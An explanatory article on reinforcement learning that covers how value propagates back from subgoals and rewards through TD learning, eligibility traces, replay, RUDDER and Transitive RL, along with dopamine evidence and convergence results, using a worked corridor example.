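# Reward shaping and the propagation of value from subgoals in reinforcement learning

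## What are value, subgoals and shaping rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings or a set of programming problems, and after each action the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent has to find out which behaviour brings the most reward over time, because it isn't given the right answers as it would be in supervised learning. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to train language models in mathematics and coding.

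Learning is hard when the reward comes only at the end of a task. A chess program that receives 1 for a win and nothing otherwise can play dozens of moves without any sign of whether it is doing well. People handle long tasks by dividing them up, and much research tries to give agents something similar, so that they can learn from progress towards the goal before they reach it. However, an agent may learn to pursue these signs of progress instead of the goal.

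### States, policies and returns

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes the situation and includes everything from the past that matters for the future. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves it to a next state and gives it a reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in every state. The task reward is the reward that defines what the designer wants, before anyone adds to it.

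For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. It starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, though a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Cell 3 contains a doorway. Entering cell 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Every other step gives 0. A task reward that is zero almost everywhere, like this one, is called a sparse reward.

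The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present moment on, with later rewards weighted down. The weighting comes from the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In the corridor, γ = 0.9. An agent that walks straight from cell 0 to cell 6 collects its reward on the sixth step, for a return of 0.9⁵, or 0.590. An agent that wanders and arrives on the 42nd step gets 0.9⁴¹, about 0.013. Only discounting gives the faster agent a higher return here. With γ = 1, both agents would have a return of 1.

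### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Reward is what the environment gives the agent at the current step, while value is the return expected from then on. Entering cell 5 gives no reward, but cell 5 has the highest value in the corridor because one more step to the right gives a reward of 1.

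A return always equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation, on which most of the theory rests:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. In words, the value of a state is the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

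V(s) = max over a of E[ r + γV(s′) | s, a ]

An agent that knows Q for the best policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q-value in its current state, without looking ahead.

The best policy in the corridor is to step right every time, and its values can be computed backward from cell 6. The episode ends there, so no more reward can follow and the cell's value is 0. A step right from cell 5 earns a reward of 1, so V(5) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. A step right from cell 4 earns no reward but leads to cell 5, so V(4) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Each cell further back has 0.9 times the value of the cell to its right.

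| Cell | 5 | 4 | 3 (doorway) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value (always step right) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| Value if a coin toss decides each step | 0.699 | 0.442 | 0.283 | 0.188 | 0.134 | 0.109 |

"True values" here means the values under the best policy, which are in the upper row. At the doorway, Q(3, right) is 0.81 and Q(3, left) is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, so the agent goes right.

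The large difference in the lower row shows that value depends on the policy as well as the state. A promising state has little value if the agent doesn't go on to use it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a key. Picking it up has no merit if the agent never goes on to open the door. In the corridor, V(3) would be 0 for an agent that always turned back at the doorway.

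### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

An agent that begins with no knowledge has to reach the goal by luck before it can learn anything about it. If a coin toss decides each step, the agent needs 42 steps on average to first reach cell 6, seven times the length of the direct route. In a corridor ten times as long, the average rises to 3,660 steps. These averages would be much higher if a wrong step set the agent back by more than one cell. If every wrong step sent it back to cell 0, the average would be 126 steps for the short corridor and more than two billion billion for the long one. Until the first success, every reward is zero, so the agent has no evidence that any cell is better than another.

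Once the agent reaches the goal, it faces a different problem. It has taken dozens of steps, some of which helped and many of which did not, and it has only a single reward from which to judge them all. Working out how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that came before it is called the credit-assignment problem, which goes back to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961).

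Pignatelli and colleagues separate the difficulties of exploration and credit assignment using a task in which the agent must collect a key, open a door with it and take the reward behind. The agent must first succeed by chance while exploring, and keep succeeding, before it can use credit assignment to identify which actions mattered. They add that common algorithms often fail to learn from a few isolated successes, and that replaying those successes more often helps considerably. They say it is an open question what success rate an algorithm needs before it starts to improve.

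Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) illustrate the distinction with a language model in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on star-shaped graphs, where several branches leave a central node and the model has to write out the path to one particular tip. Only a correct path earned a reward. They compared plain reinforcement learning with a method that assigns credit more finely to each reasoning step, one that adds rewards for progress, and one that encourages variety among the model's attempts. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, and it learned the task with all four methods. Finer credit assignment took fewer iterations than plain reinforcement learning. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model initially had no successes, and it learned nothing with any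 of the methods.

Both the credit-assignment method and the progress rewards score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually succeeding. They estimate that chance by having a model complete the answer several times from that point. If no completion ever succeeds, the estimated chance is zero before and after the step, so the step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then made the estimates with stronger models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Roughly half of the steps now received a nonzero score, but training still failed, often with the model repeating the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh guess that the stronger models were too unlike the one in training for their scores to help it.

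When the experimenters mixed in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard graphs as well, with no change to the algorithm. Easier graphs with only two branches didn't work, because the model learned to look down two branches and stop. These experiments used one small model on one artificial task, and the experimenters had to write their own versions of several methods, so the results don't prove that progress rewards can never start learning from nothing.

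Partial credit helped in one case, described in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). A coding model received a reward of 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so it had nothing to learn from when every attempt failed. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed let the model start learning, although the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. The experimenters then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. Little seemed to change for about 450 more training steps, after which the model learned to solve nearly all of the problems within its allotted number of tries.

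The difference most likely comes from the source of the partial credit. A program can pass three tests out of ten before anyone has seen it pass all ten, so the fraction of tests passed provides information before the first success. A score that depends on the chance of final success provides none until a person or another model can succeed.

### Subgoals and the word "shaping"

A subgoal is an intermediate state, or set of states, that the designer wants the agent to reach on the way to the goal. In the corridor, the subgoal is the doorway. An agent that steps at random takes 12 steps on average to reach the doorway and 42 to reach the goal. The basic appeal of subgoals is that they are close enough for the agent to find by chance. The doorway is less distinctive in the corridor than in a building with many rooms, because the agent has to pass through every other cell of the corridor too.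 In a building, routes between rooms have to go through doorways but can avoid most of the floor.

Animal trainers were rewarding progress towards a goal before computer scientists were. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping at a small wooden ball with its beak. When no swipe came, they rewarded anything remotely like one, at first just a look towards the ball, and then gradually raised the standard. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around its box. "The result amazed us", Skinner wrote in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022).

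According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in an article by Skinner on how to teach animals. The article made dog training sound so easy that a magazine writer brought Skinner a Dalmatian and asked him to make it run up a wall. Skinner did it in twenty minutes by putting horizontal stripes on the wall and rewarding the dog for jumping to higher and higher ones. The immediate signal was the photographer's flash, which he had earlier paired with cubes of beef. The dog valued the flash only because it predicted beef, and learned value plays a similar role for an artificial agent.

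Machine learning borrowed the word "shaping" and changed its meaning. Skinner raised the standard as the session went on, so a jump that earned beef early earned nothing later. Reward shaping now usually means adding extra rewards to an unchanged task reward. *Reward-Zero* (2026), a paper on deriving rewards from written task descriptions, describes it as making sparse rewards denser through intermediate rewards based on rules of thumb. Training on a sequence of increasingly hard tasks is still shaping in Skinner's sense. Prakash and Buvanesh's language model learned with the help of easier graphs but not with progress rewards, and the easier graphs were closer to what Skinner did with the pigeon.

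A shaping reward, written F, is a reward that the designer adds to the task reward R during training. If the designer gives the corridor agent a reward of 0.5 for entering the doorway, the agent will probably get its first feedback much sooner. But it now maximises the return from R + F, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best for R. A shaping reward that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged has policy invariance. The best-known way to achieve this is potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to each state and rewards the agent according to how that number changes from one state to the next.

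A subgoal like the doorway can help in three ways. First, the value the agent has learned for it can spread backwards to earlier cells, as happens in temporal-difference learning, where the agent corrects its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. Second, the designer can reward the agent for reaching it, which is reward shaping. Third, it can become the target of a lower-level policy, such as an option, which is a multi-step action like "go to the doorway" that a higher-level policy selects as if it were a single move. Backward spreading needs no extra reward from the designer, but in the corridor there is nothing to spread until the agent first enters cell 6.

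## How does value travel back from a subgoal to earlier states?

Once the corridor agent has entered cell 6, it has evidence that cell 5 is valuable but none about cell 0. Temporal-difference (TD) learning carries this evidence back one step at a time.

Temporal-difference (TD) methods learn from the difference between one prediction and the next, whereas conventional methods learned from the difference between a prediction and the final outcome. Arthur Samuel's checkers program and John Holland's "bucket brigade" both used versions of the TD approach, but it remained poorly understood until Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed such methods as a family and proved that they converge in special cases.

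### The temporal-difference update

The simplest version, TD(0), changes one value after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The symbols r and s′ mean the same as in the Bellman equation, and the arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V(s). The sum r + γV(s′) is the target. It uses the reward and next state the agent actually encountered, whereas the Bellman equation averages over the possibilities. The TD error is the target minus V(s), which is positive when the step went better than the agent's estimate implied and negative when it went worse.

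The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the agent corrects in each update. At a rate of 1 the target replaces the old estimate, while at 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the target. A rate of 1 works in the corridor because each step leads to the same place every time. In a task with randomness, it would leave each estimate equal to its latest target, so designers use small rates that average over many visits.

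The target contains V(s′), which is itself an estimate. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn during an episode, without waiting for the outcome or storing the whole path, and Sutton argued that it saves memory and computation in most real prediction problems. But an error in V(s′) also gets copied into V(s), and such errors can build up over a long task.

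Knowing V isn't enough to choose an action unless the agent also knows where each action leads. Two well-known algorithms therefore apply the same update to Q:

Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Sarsa is named after the sequence it uses, which is state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its target uses the action a′ that the agent takes next, while Q-learning's uses the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the agent steps right from cell 2 into the doorway, then steps back left because it is exploring. With the true values from the corridor, Sarsa's target for the first step is 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590, because the next action was a poor one. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Sarsa learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its mistakes, while Q-learning learns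 the value of the best behaviour even when the agent doesn't follow it.

### How fast value moves along the corridor

Suppose all values in the corridor start at 0, and the agent walks straight to the goal in every episode. Its behavior is already optimal, so we only need to measure how long its value predictions take to become accurate.

At a learning rate of 1, the first five steps of the first episode change nothing, since all rewards and estimates are still 0. The sixth step sets V(5) to 1. In the second episode, the agent steps from cell 4 into cell 5, whose value is now 1, so V(4) becomes 0.9. Each later episode corrects the next cell back, and cell 0 reaches its true value of 0.590 after six episodes.

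The process is much slower at a rate of 0.1. After one episode V(5) is 0.1. After two, V(5) is 0.19 and V(4) is only 0.009, a hundredth of its true value. There is an exact formula for cell 0:

V(0) after n episodes = 0.590 × (chance of at least 6 successes in n trials, each with probability 0.1)

The formula works even though nothing in this corridor is random, because mixing a tenth of the new target into the old estimate has the same arithmetic as copying the neighbour's value with a probability of one in ten. Value needs six such copies to get from the reward to cell 0. The chance of at least six successes in 50 episodes is 38%, so V(0) is then at 38% of its true value, or about 0.23. It takes 57 episodes to reach half its true value.

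Now suppose the agent already knows the doorway's value and keeps it fixed at 0.81. Value has to make only three moves, from the doorway to cell 2, then cell 1, then cell 0. The chance of at least three successes in 50 trials is 89%, so V(0) is about 0.52 after 50 episodes. It reaches half its true value after 27 episodes instead of 57. The doorway helps because it is close to the start and its value is already accurate.

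This saving depends on where the 0.81 comes from. An agent that had to learn it with TD(0) would first need to carry value back across the other three moves, so the landmark would only move some of the work earlier. The landmark saves work if the agent can reuse the doorway's value, for example when it starts from many different rooms, or if it gets the value from a designer or a related task. A wrong value also spreads to earlier states. If the agent kept the doorway's value fixed at 0.5, V(0) would settle at 0.36 however many episodes it completed.

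### Faster ways to pass value back

One obvious improvement is to look more than one step ahead. An n-step return adds up n actual rewards before falling back on an estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(state after n steps)

With n = 3 and a learning rate of 1, the first episode corrects the values of cells 5, 4 and 3, and the second corrects the rest. A Monte Carlo return uses every reward up to the end of the episode and no value estimates, so it corrects every cell in one episode.

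Longer returns are noisier because every chance event and choice along the way affects them. If the agent chooses its steps by coin toss, its return from cell 0 averages 0.109, but individual returns have a standard deviation of 0.145. Once the neighbouring values are accurate, the TD(0) target from cell 0 has a standard deviation of 0.011. A Monte Carlo learner therefore needs many more episodes to average out the noise, and it can't update anything until an episode ends.

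Another problem is that detours lower n-step targets. Suppose an agent in cell 2 steps into the doorway, goes back and enters the doorway again. The 3-step target for that first step to the right is 0.9³ × 0.81 = 0.590, although the step is worth 0.729 to an agent that continues sensibly. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, list this among the drawbacks of n-step returns, which assume good behaviour within each stretch of n steps. They add that designers have to tune n for each task, and that n-step returns shorten the chain of updates only by a factor of n.

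Eligibility traces remove the need to choose a single n. In this method, called TD(λ), every state has a trace, a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at each step. When a TD error occurs, every state's value changes by α × error × trace, so the states the agent visited most recently change the most. The parameter λ ranges from 0, which gives TD(0), to 1, which behaves like Monte Carlo learning. With λ = 0.8 and a learning rate of 1, the first success in the corridor raises V(0) from 0 to 0.193, and after three episodes V(0) reaches 94% of its true value. The drawbacks are that TD(λ) has to store a trace for each state, picks up some of the noise of long returns, and adds a parameter to tune. Q-learning also has to reset the traces to zero when the agent explores, because what happens after a non-greedy action is weak evidence about the best policy.

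Another approach is to store each episode and replay it, so that the agent learns more from it. If the agent replays the corridor from the last step to the first at a learning rate of 1, V(5) becomes 1, then V(4) becomes 0.9, and value reaches cell 0 in a single pass. At a rate of 0.1, one reverse pass per episode gives V(0) = 0.28 after 50 episodes, hardly better than the 0.23 of ordinary TD(0), because each update still moves a value only a tenth of the way to its target. At low learning rates, most of the benefit of replay comes from repetition. Replaying each episode ten times would produce the same 0.28 after five episodes.

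Replay needs memory to store past episodes, and replaying a few of them many times can teach the agent to treat chance outcomes as typical. It also suits Q-learning better than Sarsa, because Sarsa's update uses the next action from the stored episode, which the agent may no longer choose.

Prioritised sweeping goes further by keeping a model, a record of which states lead to which and with what reward. When a state's value changes, the algorithm calculates how much the value of each predecessor should change, then updates the predecessors in order, largest change first. After the first success in the corridor, cell 5's value changes by 1, which puts cell 4 at the front of the queue with a change of 0.9, then cell 3 with 0.81. All six values are correct before the agent takes another step. In a building, prioritised sweeping would also update side rooms that the agent had visited earlier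 but not on its successful trip, which replaying the successful episode can't do.

Sweeping depends on the agent's model, so if someone locks the doorway, sweeping will keep passing value through it until the agent corrects the model. Listing a state's predecessors is also hard when the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice.

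| Method | Episodes until V(0) is exact, at rate 1 | V(0) after 50 episodes, at rate 0.1 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 6 | 0.23 | Slow over long distances |
| TD(0), doorway held at 0.81 | 3 | 0.52 | Needs a correct value in advance |
| TD(0), one reverse pass per episode | 1 | 0.28 | Memory |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.8 | 6 (94% after 3) | 0.56 | Some noise, one more parameter |
| 3-step returns | 2 | 0.57 | Some noise, includes detours |
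| Monte Carlo | 1 | 0.59 | Most noise, must wait for the end |
| Prioritised sweeping | 1 | 0.59 (uses full updates, no rate) | Needs a model |

The corridor makes Monte Carlo learning look better than it usually is, since an agent that always walks straight ahead produces no noise.

### Moving the reward to the steps that earned it

All of these methods leave the reward at the end of the task and try to bring its value back faster. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposes moving the reward itself. It argues that long delays hurt both major approaches, TD and Monte Carlo learning. It proves that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay. In Monte Carlo learning, the number of states that a delayed reward affects can also grow exponentially.

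Not every delayed reward slows learning that much. In the corridor with a learning rate of 0.1, the first change to reach cell 0 is tiny, about 0.0000006, and each extra cell would make it at least ten times smaller. But the number of episodes needed to reach half the true value grows roughly in proportion to distance, from 57 for six steps to 117 for twelve. The argument for RUDDER is stronger in tasks with a lot of randomness and many irrelevant events between an action and its reward.

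RUDDER trains a neural network to predict an episode's total reward from its sequence of states and actions. It then replaces the delayed reward with the changes in that prediction. For example, suppose an agent must pick up a key and open a door to earn a reward of 1, with no discounting. It succeeds in 20% of all episodes and in 70% of those in which it picks up the key. Opening the door guarantees success. In a successful episode, the prediction starts at 0.2, rises to 0.7 at the key and reaches 1 at the door. The agent gets 0.2 at the start, 0.5 for the key and 0.3 for the door, which add up to the original 1. If it picks up the key but never opens the door, the prediction eventually falls from 0.7 to 0. The agent then gets −0.7, which brings its total to 0.

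Because the total for each episode stays the same, so does the ranking of policies. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that any redistribution of this kind keeps the same optimal policies, even an inaccurate one. In the ideal redistribution, the expected reward at each step is the change in Q from the previous step:

expected new reward = Q(present state, action) − Q(previous state, action)

Here Q refers to the original task. The expected sum of all future rewards is then zero at every point. In the example, an agent holding the key has a 70% chance of gaining 0.3 and a 30% chance of losing 0.7, which average to zero. To learn the value of picking up the key, the agent only has to average the reward it gets at that moment, however long the walk to the door takes.

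The formula looks like potential-based shaping, but shaping keeps the delayed reward and adds to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning can still be exponentially slow if the delayed reward stays in place. They report that on artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than TD(λ) and reward shaping. It also improved a standard algorithm's scores on Atari video games, most clearly in games with delayed rewards.

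The method replaces the problem of passing value back with a prediction problem, which has its own difficulties. The network needs completed episodes with different outcomes, so it can't help an agent that has never succeeded. The ideal redistribution is specific to one policy, so it has to change as the agent improves. The new reward for a step also depends on the step before it, which breaks the usual assumption that the present state contains everything relevant. And the network may give the key no credit if seeing the open door is enough to predict success, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call "explaining away". They also note that it is difficult to prove that the whole procedure ends at an optimal policy.

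Later methods simplified the redistribution, according to a short survey in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). One method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's total. Another fits the total using only a random selection of steps, which takes less computation but is less accurate. The crudest divides the total equally among all steps. In the corridor without discounting, each step of a direct walk would get 1/6 and each step of a 42-step walk would get 1/42. Steps that tend to appear in short episodes would get more credit on average, although useful and useless steps within any single episode would get equal credit.

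### Joining two halves of a route

The known doorway shortened the chain of updates along the corridor because it split the route in two. An agent could go further by learning both halves at once, splitting each half again, and joining the results. This is the idea behind Transitive RL, which Park and colleagues developed for agents that must learn to reach any state from any other. The agent learns offline, from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour.

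Let d(s,g) be the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g. Going through some subgoal w can't be shorter than the shortest route, so

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

The two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route. Park and colleagues define the value of reaching g from s as V(s,g) = γ to the power d(s,g), which turns the sum of distances into a product of values. The update is

V(s,g) ← max over w of V(s,w) × V(w,g)

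The starting points are a value of 1 for a state the agent is already in and γ for a state one step away. In the corridor, the routes from cell 0 to the doorway and from the doorway to cell 6 each take three steps and have a value of 0.729. Their product is 0.531, the correct value for the whole route. (The earlier figure of 0.590 has one fewer factor of 0.9 because the corridor's reward arrives on entering cell 6.)

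Once the agent knows all one-step routes, each round of updates doubles the maximum length of the routes it knows, to two steps, then four, then eight. A route of 1,000 steps takes ten rounds, while TD(0) would have to extend the one-step routes 999 times. The ten-round figure assumes well-placed subgoals, but Park and colleagues prove that random ones suffice in an idealised setting with a separate table entry for every pair of states. When a route is cut at a random point, the longer piece averages at most three quarters of the original length, so the expected number of rounds for n steps is at most log n / log(4/3), or about 24 for 1,000 steps.

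When a neural network estimates the values, some of the thousands of candidate subgoals w will have values that are too high by accident, and taking the maximum over w selects those. Earlier methods based on the same inequality failed almost completely on the hardest robot tasks for which Park and colleagues report results. Transitive RL considers only subgoals that lie between the start and the goal on the same recorded path. When the experimenters instead used random subgoals from the whole dataset, performance fell substantially. Transitive RL also replaces the strict maximum with a softer one, which pulls estimates up towards good routes without relying entirely on the highest estimate.

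They tested the method on simulated robots in tasks of up to 3,000 steps. In one, a humanoid robot had to walk through a giant maze. In the others, a robot arm had to solve a puzzle by pressing buttons that also changed the state of other buttons. The table gives success rates averaged over five goals per task.

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
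| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13% | 37% | 51% |

One-step TD did badly on all three tasks, as the corridor calculation suggests it would. Transitive RL did clearly better than Monte Carlo returns in the puzzles but no better in the maze. Park and colleagues also tried n-step returns with six values of n between 1 and 100. With the best n for each task, n-step returns did about as well as Transitive RL, so the main practical advantage of Transitive RL over them is that it does not require tuning n.

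On a wider set of mostly shorter tasks, Transitive RL had the best average score, but by a smaller margin, and it sometimes did much worse than other methods. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, it succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 85% for a method related to Monte Carlo learning. The theory also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the task is to reach a state as quickly as possible. Park and colleagues leave open whether the approach can give unbiased values in environments with randomness, or work with rewards in general.

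### Evidence from dopamine

Animals also seem to pass value back from rewards to the signals that precede them. Psychologists call such a signal a conditioned reinforcer, and the flash that Skinner's Dalmatian worked for is an example. Dopamine neurons respond to both these signals and rewards, and many neuroscientists think this activity represents a TD error. If so, the response should move gradually from the reward back to the signal during learning. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, found such a shift in mice learning to associate a smell with water. The peak moved about 4 milliseconds earlier per trial. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, found no such shift. They propose that animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it. When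 one cue predicted a second cue that predicted sugar water, dopamine responses to both cues rose together, although value passed back one step at a time should have reached the second cue first. Mice still learned about the first cue when the experimenters suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports results in mice that conflict with the causal theory and fit TD learning, if the model properly represents the time between trials. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, stimulated neurons that carry a value-like signal and found that dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the stimulation, much as a TD error would. This is good evidence that the brain can compute the error, but it doesn't settle whether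 value moves back one moment at a time, because some TD models predict no gradual shift, as Amo and colleagues point out. Animals may also combine methods. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) found that, in rats searching a maze for food, value spread step by step along the paths they had taken, and that the rats also used an internal model to infer values elsewhere in the maze, much as prioritised sweeping does.

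## When do these value estimates become correct, and when do they fail?

In the corridor, TD learning approached the true values at every learning rate, and the rate affected only how long this took. A general proof shows that the estimates approach the true values in any task where the agent can store a separate value for every state. Most practical tasks have far too many states for that, and in those tasks the same update can settle on wrong values or make the estimates grow without limit.

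### Why a table of values converges

The proof starts with an idealised agent that knows how the environment works and updates every state at once. In one sweep, it replaces each V(s) with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the best policy. This update is called the Bellman operator. A sweep leaves the true values unchanged because they already satisfy the equation.

Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than some amount e. The reward r is the same whether the agent uses true or estimated values, so it adds no error. The next state's value is wrong by at most e, an average of such errors can't exceed e, and multiplying by γ leaves at most γe. Choosing the best action does no harm either. If two lists of numbers differ by at most γe in every position, then their largest entries also differ by at most γe. Therefore

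largest error after a sweep ≤ γ × largest error before it

Mathematicians call an operator with this property a contraction. If all values in the corridor start at 0, the largest error is 1, at cell 5. It falls to 0.9 after one sweep, 0.81 after two, and 0 after six. If the values of cells 0 to 5 start at 5 instead, they take 21 sweeps to become correct, because neighbouring cells are updated from each other's inflated values, which shrink only through discounting. With γ = 0.99, this would take more than 160 sweeps. Contraction is slow when γ is close to 1, but long tasks need such a γ for a distant goal to have much effect on the values of early states.

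A real agent sees only one next state at a time, so its target equals the Bellman operator's output plus random noise. Tsitsiklis analysed Q-learning in this form, as a repeated small step towards the operator's output in the presence of noise. For the noise to average out, the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃… that a state receives on successive visits must satisfy two conditions:

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

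The first condition ensures that the agent can correct any initial error, however large. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on violate it because they shrink too fast, and half of the initial error would remain forever even with a constant, noise-free target. The second condition makes the noise die away. A constant rate of 0.1 violates it, and the estimate then keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation about 23% as large as that of the individual targets. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions and make the estimate a plain average of all targets so far. Designers still often prefer a small constant rate, because early targets in TD learning are based on poor estimates, and their influence on a plain average fades slowly.

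With these rates, bounded rewards and γ below 1, TD(0) converges with probability 1 to the true values of a fixed policy if the agent keeps returning to every state. Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values if the agent also keeps trying every action in every state. The agent's behavior doesn't otherwise matter, so an agent that picks actions at random would still learn the values of walking straight to the goal.

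The requirement to keep trying everything is essential. Suppose all Q-values in the corridor start at 0, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value, going left when there is a tie. It stays in cell 0 forever. Its TD error is zero at every step and its estimates match everything it has experienced, yet every value it needs for the walk to the goal is wrong by more than half.

Q-learning is an off-policy method because it can learn about one policy from another policy's actions, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. Singh et al. explain that a convergence proof for an on-policy method must specify more about how the agent explores, since the updates depend on the actions it takes. For Sarsa to reach the optimal values, the agent must keep exploring forever, but less and less often.

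### When states share weights

Where states hardly ever repeat exactly, as with camera images, designers replace the table with function approximation, which calculates values from a limited set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the linear case, each state has a list of features x₁, x₂ and so on, and the value is a weighted sum:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

After each step, TD(0) changes every weight by α × TD error × the corresponding feature of the current state. This also changes the value estimate of every other state that shares those features. The agent can therefore generalise to states it has never visited, but correcting one state's estimate can make another's worse, so the argument that tabular estimates become correct no longer applies.

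For example, suppose the designer gives cells 0 to 2 of the corridor one shared value and cells 3 to 5 another. The best fit is the average of the true values in each group, which is 0.659 for the first and 0.903 for the second. If the agent always walks straight to the goal, TD(0) settles on 0.625 and 0.833 instead. In the second group, the steps from cells 3 and 4 lead to a cell with the same shared value B, so their targets are both 0.9B, while the last step has a target of 1. The average of the three targets equals B when B = 0.833. This is too low because two of the targets discount B for a step, but the shared value does not rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. Across all six cells, the root-mean-square error is 29% larger than that of the best fit.

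Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that such errors have a limit. Their theorem covers linear TD(λ) for a fixed policy in a task that goes on indefinitely, and they note that the same ideas apply to tasks with episodes. The agent must learn from the states that the policy actually visits, in the order it visits them. The features must not duplicate one another, and the learning rates must satisfy the two conditions above. The weights then converge with probability 1 to a unique solution, and

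error of the solution ≤ (1 − λγ) / (1 − γ) × error of the best fit

Here the error is a root-mean-square average in which each state counts according to how often the policy visits it. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 for TD(0), 2.8 for λ = 0.8 and 1 for λ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the factor for TD(0) is 100. A tighter bound, credited to V. Papavassiliou in a footnote, lowers the TD(0) factors to about 2.3 and 7.1. The real penalty can be much smaller, as with the 29% in the corridor. If some choice of weights gives exactly the right values, the best fit has no error and TD learning finds it.

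The proof depends on the agent using the policy's own data. Each update moves the values towards the Bellman operator's output and then projects the result onto the values that the features can express. If states are weighted by how often the policy visits them, the first step multiplies the error by at most γ, and the projection can't increase it. But if the data come from elsewhere, the projection weights the states differently and can increase the error by more than the first step reduces it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any fixed way of sampling states that ignores where the policy goes, there is a task and a feature that make TD(0) diverge.

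Their theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps changing its policy as it learns, as most agents do, or nonlinear approximators such as neural networks. They constructed a three-state task with no rewards in which a nonlinear approximator diverges even on data generated by the policy being evaluated, though they called the example somewhat contrived.

### The deadly triad

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example to illustrate how value estimates can diverge. The first state has a feature of 1 and the second a feature of 2, so with a single weight w, their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0.

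Suppose the agent learns only from the step between the two states. The target is γ × 2w, and the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w × [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, the agent moves from a state with an estimated value of 1 to one with an estimated value of 2, and the update raises w to 1.08 to reduce the apparent error. This also raises the second state's estimate to 2.16, so the next error is larger. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth, since the multiplier exceeds 1 for any positive α when γ is above 0.5.

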